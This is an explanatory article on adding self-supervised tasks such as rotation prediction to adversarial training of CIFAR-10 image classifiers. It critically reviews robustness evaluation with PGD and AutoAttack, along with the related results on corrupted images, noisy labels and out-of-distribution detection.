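# Self-supervised auxiliary tasks as regularizers for adversarial robustness

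## Adversarial training, self-supervised tasks and the measurement of robustness

An image classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has altered by an amount too small for a person to notice. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right when an attacker may alter them. The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

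Since 2019, several groups have added a self-supervised task to adversarial training. The labels for such a task can be computed from the image itself, without a human annotator. For example, the network might learn to predict which way up an image is as well as to name the object in it. The second task acts as a regularizer, an added constraint that narrows the range of solutions training arrives at. The groups hope that these solutions are harder to attack.

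Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each image has three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Suppose a classifier assigns an image x to its correct class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any valid image z within a distance ε of x for which a class other than c scores highest. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its value means little without a specified distance measure.

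Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 8/255, the usual choice on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in an image, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is ordinary Euclidean length, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can change one number by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 brightness steps each.

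Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ is the network's weights, (x, y) is an image and its label from the data D, and δ is the perturbation. L is the classification loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches within the budget for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images.

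Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient shows which direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the gradient's magnitude, α sets the step size, and Π clips any change that exceeds the budget back to its limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

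With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, for example 127, and here it moves in steps of 2. If the gradient at this pixel is +0.003, the value rises by 2 to 129, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The projection Π then returns it to 128, the upper limit. The other 3,071 values in the image have moved too, which changes the gradient everywhere. At this pixel it is now −0.0007, so the second step lowers the value to 126. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image in CIFAR-10 training and twenty (PGD-20) for their hardest test.

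Updating the weights on the attacked image is a valid descent step for the outer problem if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice, but justify the method by observing that the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training. A wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean test images with normal training, but 87.3% with adversarial training.

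TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes that price adjustable. They split the robust error into the natural error (clean images the classifier gets wrong) and the boundary error (images it gets right but which lie within ε of a decision boundary), and minimize a loss with one term for each:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

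The first term trains the model to classify the clean image correctly. The second trains it to give the same answer on the clean and attacked images, without using the label. In practice the second term is often a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as in the TRADES formula in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The original notation for β is 1/λ. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61%.

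### Tasks whose labels come free

Rotation prediction is the simplest of the self-supervised tasks. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train a network to predict which rotation was applied. The loss is the four-class cross-entropy, averaged over the four copies. Quarter turns need only flips and transpositions of the pixel grid, so they leave no resampling artifacts that the network could use to identify the rotation.

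The argument for rotation prediction is that a network can't detect that a dog is upside down without locating the dog and encoding how dogs usually stand. This doesn't hold for round objects, which look much the same at any rotation. Some evidence supports the argument. The rotation network's activations are strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads. A network whose first two blocks learned only from rotations, with labels used only for the last block, reached 91.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.80% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout.

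The jigsaw task depends more directly on layout. Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut an image into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffle the nine tiles and train a network to identify the shuffle. Nine tiles have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, too many to treat each as a class, so they fix a list of 1,000 orders in advance and use an order's position on the list as its label.

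Much of their design effort went into blocking shortcuts, which are ways of solving the puzzle without learning anything about objects. A network can match edges across neighbouring tiles, compare colours, or exploit the faint colour fringes that a camera lens produces. They leave random gaps between tiles, 11 pixels on average, to counter edge matching, and they jitter the colour channels and mix in greyscale images to counter the two colour shortcuts. They also show many different shuffles of the same picture, since with only one the network could learn a fixed position for each tile.

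*Selfie* (Trinh, Luong and Le, 2019) hides patches instead of shuffling them. It divides a 32 × 32 image into sixteen patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The network receives 75% or 50% of the patches and compresses them into one vector. Given the location of a hidden patch, it must then pick the correct patch from all the hidden patches of that image, which gives four or eight classes. The network therefore doesn't have to predict exact pixel values.

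Contrastive learning has no fixed classes at all. In SimCLR, the version that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, a program makes two random variants of every image in a batch of N by cropping, distorting colours and blurring. That gives 2N variants. For variant i with partner j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

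where z is the network's output vector for a variant, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. One can read it as a classification problem with 2N − 1 candidates: find the variant that came from the same picture. At the largest batch size in the SimCLR experiments, 8,192 images, each variant has one right partner and 16,382 wrong ones. Minimizing the loss pulls partners together and pushes everything else apart.

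Shortcuts appear here too. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour histogram, which is enough to match them, so SimCLR needs the colour distortion.

Rotation prediction trains a network to detect the transformation applied to an image, whereas a contrastive loss trains it to produce similar outputs despite the transformation. The contrastive loss resembles the label-free term in TRADES, which also pulls together the outputs for two versions of one image.

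### One network, two heads

To combine such a task with classification, researchers let both share most of one network. The body, everything up to the last layer, turns an image into a vector of features. Two small output heads read that vector. On CIFAR-10 with rotation prediction, one head returns ten class scores and the other returns four rotation scores. The training loss is a weighted sum:

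$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{self}}$$

Each head learns only from its own loss, and the body learns from both. One can discard the second head after training, so the final classifier is no larger or slower than one trained without it. If the feature vector has 128 entries and the rotation head is a single linear layer, the head has 4 × 128 + 4 = 516 parameters. A head this small can do little by itself, so the body has to learn the features that the rotation task needs.

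This is co-training, in which both losses act in every update until training stops. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) uses λ = 0.5 and reports higher robust accuracy than adversarial training alone. The formula leaves open whether the rotated images are clean or attacked, and whether the attack targets the classification loss, the self-supervised loss or their sum, as *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) points out.

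The alternative is pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) first train the body on a self-supervised task alone, then attach a classification head and train on class labels. Fine-tuning can be partial, with the body frozen, or full, with all weights updated. Either stage can include adversarial attacks, and fine-tuning that includes them is called adversarial fine-tuning.

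"Regularizer" can mean different things in co-training and pretraining. The auxiliary loss affects the weights of the network's body throughout co-training, whereas in pretraining it only sets their initial values, and full fine-tuning can move them arbitrarily far from there. A gain from one method is therefore weak evidence for a gain from the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a zebra to illustrate why learning to predict an image's rotation should help a classifier resist small pixel changes. Stripes may be enough to recognize a zebra, but they look much the same upside down, so predicting the rotation requires the animal's shape. If a classifier relies on texture and other fine pixel statistics, a small perturbation can overturn its decision. If the features shared by the two tasks also have to encode shape and layout, the attacker should need to change more.

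This is plausible, but it could fail in at least two ways. A task that should require shape may be solvable through shortcuts, as the work on blocking them shows. Adding the two losses also does not force the classification head to use the shape features. The body could represent both shape and stripes, and the classification head could still rely on the stripes.

Clean accuracy cannot show whether a self-supervised task improves robustness. When Trinh and colleagues pretrained with Selfie and used the full set of CIFAR-10 labels, clean accuracy rose only from 95.5% to 95.7%. Any robustness benefit has to be measured under attack, and the result depends heavily on which attack is used.

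### What a robust accuracy measures

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. An attack can only give an upper bound on it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but when an attack fails, the image counts as robust even if the search missed one. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, seven-step PGD and PGD-20, and got robust accuracies of 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8%.

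The errors can be much larger than that when a model has gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient doesn't lead to them. One cause is the scale of the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but moves the probability of the top class very close to 1, where the cross-entropy loss is flat. If the gap between the top logit and the rest is 110, the other classes get probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

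Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. Zhang and colleagues also list five gradient-masking defences on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under stronger attacks.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

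- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself. It opens with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far. It catches images on which PGD-20's fixed step overshoots or gets stuck.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on another loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with a minus sign. Logits of 10, 8 and 3 give −2/7, and so do logits of 1,000, 800 and 300, so scaling can't flatten it. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
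- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. It follows the gradients of the logits themselves, and so can succeed where the gradient of the loss has vanished.
- **Square** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries, and needs only the model's output scores. It catches models whose gradients are useless or misleading.

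Four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's evaluation show why one attack isn't enough to measure robustness. The first was adversarially trained as described above, and the other three use defences by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al. All figures are accuracies in percent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
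|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point on the adversarially trained model. Pang's model appears highly robust under APGD-CE but has no robustness. On Xiao's model, FAB finds no adversarial examples and random search succeeds more often than every gradient-based attack, which strongly suggests that the gradients are misleading. The combined robust accuracy for Xiao's model is lower than the accuracy under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. It is still an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new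 defences, without claiming that it is the strongest possible attack.

An auxiliary loss changes the weights of the network's body, which may also change the scale of the logits and the shape of the loss surface. If a rotation head raises accuracy under PGD-20, there may be fewer adversarial examples within the budget, or there may be just as many and PGD-20 finds fewer of them. To check for this, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them by backpropagation, and found no sign of gradient masking. SPSA is a useful check against vanished gradients, but a weaker one than AutoAttack, which didn't exist yet.

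## Rotation prediction as a second loss in adversarial training

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their two-headed network at NeurIPS 2019. It correctly classified 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images under PGD-20, compared with 44.8% for the same network trained without the rotation head. They also reported gains in settings without an attacker, including blurred or noisy images, training sets with wrong labels, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

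### The loss for one image

The network is a 40-2 Wide ResNet, which has 40 layers and twice the usual number of channels in each. The class head and the rotation head both take the output of the penultimate layer as input.

For an image x with label y, training first runs PGD to get an attacked image x′ and then minimizes

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}(x',y)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r\in\{0^\circ,90^\circ,180^\circ,270^\circ\}}L_{\text{rot}}(R_r(x'),r),\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

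where R_r turns the image by r, and L_class and L_rot are the cross-entropies of the two heads. The perturbation comes before the rotation, so all four copies carry the same perturbation, turned along with the picture. The classification loss uses only the upright copy. Nothing in the objective asks the network to recognize an upside-down frog as a frog.

Suppose x′ shows a frog and the class head gives "frog" a probability of 0.5. The classification loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose the rotation head gives the correct rotations of the four copies probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The rotation losses are then 0.11, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.51, which average 0.30. With the rotation loss weighted by 0.5, the total loss is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.84.

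The rotation term makes up 18% of that total, but the gradient determines how the weights change. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. This is 0.5 for the class. Each rotation has a weight of 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125, so the four together give 0.125 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.125. On this image, the rotation task therefore influences the weights about a quarter as strongly as classification does.

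During training, the attack also targets the rotation head. PGD takes ten steps of size 2/256, each meant to increase the sum of the two losses, this time without the factor of 0.5. In the example, that sum is 0.99. A quarter turn only moves pixels, so backpropagation carries the gradient at each pixel in a rotated copy back to that pixel's original position. For example, a counterclockwise quarter turn moves the fifth pixel from the left in the top row to the fifth position from the bottom in the left column, and the gradient there is added to the original pixel's gradient.

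The gradients of the two losses can have opposite signs at a pixel. If the classification gradient is +0.003 and the averaged rotation gradient is −0.004, the sum is −0.001 and PGD lowers the pixel value, although raising it would have increased the classification loss. Each step of the joint attack should therefore be somewhat weaker against the class head than a step of ordinary PGD. At test time the attack uses only the classification loss, which is the right choice because an attacker gains nothing from fooling the rotation head when nobody uses it.

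The remaining settings are batches of 128 images, random crops and mirroring, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and decreases along a cosine curve, and weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these values as standard, so the gain is less likely to come from tuning the learning rate or weight decay in favour of the rotation model.

### What an update costs

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. With ten attack steps, ordinary adversarial training needs ten forward-backward passes through the network to build each attacked image and one more to update the weights.

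The rotation loss needs four copies of the image, and the 0° copy is identical to the image that the class head already receives. An implementation can run that image once and pass its features to both heads, or run it twice. The published formula allows either. Kucer and colleagues describe turning b images into a rotated batch of 4b alongside the original batch, which would mean running the upright image twice.

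| Training | Upright copy | Attack passes | Update passes | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Rotation loss in the weight update only | shared | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Rotation loss in the weight update only | run twice | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rotation loss in the update and the attack | shared | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Rotation loss in the update and the attack | run twice | 50 | 5 | 55 |

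Rotation prediction adds three or four passes per image, roughly a third more computation, if the attack leaves out the rotation head. If the attack includes it, every rotated copy goes through the network at every attack step. This adds 33 or 44 passes per image, so training takes four or five times as much computation.

Self-supervision requires neither a larger model nor more data, which Hendrycks and colleagues present as an advantage. But the joint attack uses a lot of extra computation, and they don't compare it with other ways of using the same amount. The computation a convolutional network needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so the same amount would be enough for ordinary adversarial training of a network about twice as wide. Their results don't show whether the wider network would be more robust than the one trained with rotation prediction.

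### Accuracy under attack

The main comparison has three models with the same architecture. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 83.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the model with the rotation head classifies about 70 fewer correctly without an attack and about 560 more correctly under attack. Zhang and colleagues' decomposition for TRADES splits the error under attack into natural and boundary error. The natural error rises from 15.8 to 16.5 points, while the boundary error, on images that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them, falls from 39.4 to 33.1. The improvement therefore comes from PGD succeeding less often on objects the model recognizes, rather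 than from better recognition in general, as expected from the shape argument.

Each model has a single reported figure, with no spread over repeated training runs. Sampling error from 10,000 test images is about half a point per model, far too little to explain a difference of 5.6 points. Variation between training runs adds to that error and is harder to judge from the published results, but it would have to be unusually large to produce such a gap.

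PGD-20 takes steps of 2/256 and PGD-100 takes steps of 0.3/256. PGD-100 finds no more adversarial examples than PGD-20 despite its longer, finer search, so the attack seems to have converged. This rules out the possibility that the gain arises only because the rotation head slows PGD down so that 20 steps are no longer enough.

The experiment doesn't rule out that PGD converges to the wrong place. Hendrycks and colleagues justify their focus on PGD by citing Mądry and colleagues, who call it "a universal first-order adversary", meaning that no other gradient-based attack should do much better. Croce and Hein's evaluation roughly supports this for ordinary adversarial training, but not for the defence by Pang et al., which looked robust until they changed the attack's loss. The rotation model is much closer to ordinary adversarial training, since it only adds one small head, but the experiment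 includes no attack with a different loss.

A second test varies the attack's budget from 4/255 to 10/255 on the same models, which were trained at 8/255. The rotation model's advantage grows with the budget. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that the rotation model can withstand perturbations up to 11% larger than the baseline can, with no loss of accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, 11% is slightly less than one additional brightness step.

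The growing gap fits a real gain in robustness, because a model that was simply better at recognizing objects should have its advantage at small budgets too. It also fits gradient masking, in which PGD misses more and more adversarial examples as the budget grows. The test stops at 10/255, but a much larger budget would have been an easy way to tell the two apart. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% here. If PGD left the accuracy well above that, it would be failing to find adversarial examples that certainly exist.

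The direct check for masking is SPSA, which shifts all the pixels a little in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and averages many comparisons to estimate the slope. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they noticed no degradation "compared to standard PGD training", but they give neither an accuracy nor the number of queries. The phrase could mean that the rotation model kept its 50.4% accuracy, or only that it did no worse than the baseline. SPSA also needs many queries to work well, since a rough estimate of 3,072 slopes makes the attack weak. A failed SPSA attack with unknown settings is therefore only modest evidence against masking.

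### A smaller gain over TRADES

Ordinary PGD training was no longer the strongest defence in 2019, so Hendrycks and colleagues also added rotation prediction to TRADES. Their best combined model has 1.22 points more robust accuracy than TRADES alone and 7.79 points more than PGD training, so TRADES alone is 6.57 points better than PGD training.

If the 7.79 points refer to the same baseline of 44.8%, the four robust accuracies are:

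- 44.8% for PGD training
- 50.4% for PGD training with rotations
- about 51.4% for TRADES
- about 52.6% for TRADES with rotations

TRADES without a self-supervised task does about a point better than PGD training with rotations. If the gains from TRADES and rotation prediction were independent, they would add up to about 12 points, but together they yield fewer than 8. The gains may overlap because both methods make the features less sensitive to small pixel changes, so rotation prediction adds less once TRADES is in use. A network this small may also be close to the highest robust accuracy it can reach. Testing a larger network would help distinguish these explanations, since the gain from rotations should recover if the second is correct.

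Even the 1.22-point gain is uncertain. It comes from the best-performing combination, which suggests that there were several, and picking the best of several inflates the result a little. The gain also isn't much larger than the sampling error. And the paper doesn't give the clean accuracy of the TRADES models or their value of β. Raising β alone can increase robust accuracy by several points while lowering clean accuracy, so the gain could just reflect a different position on the same trade-off.

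The PGD baseline may be weak for a different reason, robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls on test images while it still rises on training images. According to the documentation of the *robust overfitting* code repository, stopping training early improves the robust test error of PGD training by 8%, enough to match or slightly beat TRADES. Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention early stopping in their account of the adversarial experiment. Their baseline reaches 44.8%, about a point below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published two years earlier for a wider network.

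If the baseline had overfitted, the rotation head may have helped mainly by slowing the overfitting. That would be a regularizing effect, but early stopping also has one, without adding computation to training. The TRADES result would then be a better guide to how much rotation prediction adds to a well-run baseline, and the gain would be closer to one point than six. Curves of robust accuracy during training would help to settle this, but the paper includes none for this experiment.

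### Whether the attack needs the rotation head

The method adds the rotation loss to both what the weights minimize and what the attack maximizes in adversarial training. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues retrain the network with the rotation loss but attack only the class head. They find that this performs similarly to the full method and conclude that the rotation loss itself is the crucial component. Adding the rotation loss only to the attack would make little sense, because attacking an untrained rotation head would add only noise.

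Dropping the joint attack would reduce the passes per image from 44 or 55 to 14 or 15. It would also narrow down the explanation for the gain in robustness. The joint attack trains the class head on perturbations that differ from those of ordinary PGD, and greater variety among them might explain the gain. If the gain remains without the joint attack, it must come from the rotation task's effect on the shared features.

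The appendix gives no accuracies for this variant, so "similarly" may include a difference of a point or two. The finding is also disputed. Kucer and colleagues used a different network and one random rotation per image, and gained 1.1 points when the attack used only the classification loss and 3.4 points when it used both losses.

### The reviewers' objections

The three published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly about why the method works. The first reviewer liked its simplicity but asked what is special about rotations and whether any self-supervised task would do, and guessed that training on rotated images produces blurrier features. The second reviewer asked the same about auxiliary tasks in general, including those that need human labels, and also asked which of the two changes to adversarial training was responsible for the gain. This reviewer raised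 the score slightly after the rebuttal but stayed on the negative side, because the argument for rotations needed a comparison with a task that doesn't involve them.

This objection is fair, since the experiment compares a network that has the rotation task with one that has no second task. The rotation model also computes its gradients from four or five images for every one the baseline uses, and any second task built on the same copies would have that advantage. Crediting the gain to shape would require a control task that also uses four altered copies of each image but that a network can solve from texture alone.

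The third reviewer regarded self-supervision as a kind of data augmentation (enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images) and so found the improvements unsurprising. If that were the whole explanation, dropping the rotation head and training the classifier on rotated images with their class labels should work as well. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on blurred and noisy images, where it lowered accuracy, but they report no such test under adversarial attack.

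The first reviewer also worried about clean accuracy, which falls from 94.8% with normal training to 83.5% with the full method. Adversarial training accounts for 10.6 of the 11.3 points lost, and the rotation head accounts for the other 0.7.

The area chair's main concern about the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues was its lack of theoretical justification, but the chair still recommended accepting it because empirical results often come before theory. None of the three reviews discusses the choice of attacks or the small gain over TRADES. The third reviewer counted the use of several datasets, including ImageNet, in the paper's favour, but ImageNet appears only in the experiments on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence on adversarial examples comes from CIFAR-10 and a single architecture.

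## The rotation head and uncertainty: corrupted images, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

In their other experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues train and test without adversarial examples. The results therefore show how rotation prediction affects a standard classifier, but not whether an adversarially trained network would gain the same benefits.

### Blurred and noisy images

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, blur, noise and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The corruption is often easy to see, but it doesn't target a particular network's weaknesses as an attack does. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the 40-2 Wide ResNet with and without the rotation head and didn't tune either network on the corrupted images.

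The rotation head raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5%. Corruption lowered the baseline's accuracy by 22.4 points and the rotation model's by 18.6, so most of the gain on corrupted images comes from better resistance to corruption. The largest improvements were 11.6 points on Gaussian noise and 11.4 on glass blur. Both destroy fine texture but leave an object's outline mostly visible, which fits the argument that rotation prediction makes a network rely more on shape. The JPEG compression result fits less well, because JPEG also removes fine detail but was the only corruption on which the rotation model did slightly worse than the baseline.

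This experiment also tests whether rotation prediction is just data augmentation. When Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the rotation head and trained the classifier on rotated images with their class labels, average accuracy on corrupted images fell 8.6 points to 63.7%. A likely reason is that augmentation trains the network to give the same answer at every orientation, so the shared features can discard the orientation, which rotation prediction forces them to keep. But the comparison slightly disadvantages augmentation, because the test images are all upright and a network that must also recognize upside-down trucks has a harder task. The paper doesn't give this network's accuracy on clean images, so part of the drop could be a general loss of accuracy.

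It isn't clear that the 4.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 extends to other datasets. A public draft of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues contains a disabled table for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. In that table, average accuracy on corrupted images rises only from 47.2% to 47.5%. The published version omits the table, and the figures may be preliminary.

### Wrong labels

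In the label-noise experiments, some training labels are wrong but the test labels are correct. At corruption strength s, each training label is replaced with probability s by a class drawn at random from all K classes. The draw can return the correct class, so a strength of 0.5 makes 45% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated training at eleven strengths from 0 to 1 and averaged the test errors.

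They also combined rotation prediction with Gold Loss Correction (GLC). GLC uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, then trains a classifier that corrects for these errors. The table gives average test errors in percent.

| Dataset and training | No correction | GLC, 5% trusted | GLC, 10% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 27.4 | 14.6 | 11.6 |
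| CIFAR-10, rotations | 21.8 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, normal | 52.6 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100, rotations | 47.4 | 43.2 | 36.8 |

The averages without correction include a label corruption strength of 1, where the labels contain no information and any method should have an error of about 90% on CIFAR-10. Excluding that point lowers the average error from roughly 21% to 15%.

On CIFAR-10, adding rotations to GLC with 5% trusted labels helps more than raising the share of trusted labels to 10%. On CIFAR-100, rotations without any trusted labels beat GLC with 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues find this surprising, since GLC is designed to handle label noise. But 5% of the CIFAR-100 training set is only 2,500 images, or 25 per class, and GLC has to estimate a table of 100 × 100 probabilities from them.

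Rotation labels stay correct no matter how many class labels are wrong, so the rotation task could plausibly act as a regularizer here. But the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The rotation models first trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on rotation prediction alone, then for 40 epochs on both losses. Pretraining may have given them good features before they were trained on any wrong labels, and the short second stage left less time to memorize those labels.

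The results without label noise support the second possibility. There, the rotation models had an error 1.3 points higher than normally trained models on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues write that longer fine-tuning can remove the gap on CIFAR-100 but leads to overfitting on noisy labels. Some of the gain under noise may therefore come from stopping early, which needs no rotation head.

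According to a disabled paragraph in the draft by Hendrycks and colleagues, leaving out the pretraining hurts, fine-tuning on the class labels alone is significantly worse, and training for 40 epochs without pretraining doesn't work either. If these claims are right, both the pretraining and the second loss contribute. But the paragraph has no numbers, and a note beside one of the claims is a reminder to rerun the experiments.

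### Scoring an unfamiliar image

A CIFAR-10 classifier given a photograph of a house number still assigns it to one of its ten classes, such as frog or truck. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag such unfamiliar images. A detector gives each image an anomaly score, which should be higher for unfamiliar ones.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 3 against 4). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

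The baseline detector uses the highest class probability. A classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar images, so a low maximum counts as anomalous. Hendrycks and colleagues replace this with a score that uses both heads:

$$\mathrm{KL}[U\,\|\,p(y\mid x)]+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}L_{\text{rot}}(R_r(x),r)$$

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 0.1. The KL term measures how far the class head's output p is from U. The second term is the average rotation loss over the four copies of the image.

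As printed, the score adds a KL term that is larger for familiar images to a rotation term that is larger for unfamiliar ones. For example, if the class head gives a familiar frog a probability of 0.991 for "frog" and 0.001 for each other class, and the rotation head gives every correct rotation 0.9, the KL term is 3.92 and the rotation term is 0.11. If an unfamiliar image gets 0.55 for its top class, 0.05 for each other class and 0.4 for every correct rotation, the KL term is 0.45 and the rotation term is 0.92. The detector would flag the frog, because its total is 4.02 and the unfamiliar image's is only 1.37.

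With a minus sign before the KL term, the scores are −3.81 and 0.46, which is the right order. The plus sign is probably a misprint. The KL term is usually the larger of the two, so a detector that added it should do worse than chance, but the reported AUROCs are all above 90%. This is still an inference from the results, and the draft has the same plus sign.

The training loss for this experiment also differs from the one in adversarial training. It sums the four rotation losses instead of averaging them and multiplying by 0.5, so each rotation has eight times as much weight. *SSD* (2021), which proposes a contrastive outlier detector, points out that the weight of such an added loss may need tuning for each dataset.

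### Near and far outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 detector on eight sets of unfamiliar images and averaged the results over five runs. Three are sets of artificial noise or blobs, which both detectors handle well. The table shows the results for the other five, in percent. FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

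| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, rotations | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4 | 8.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.5 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 28.7 |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Mean of all eight | 91.4 | 96.2 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

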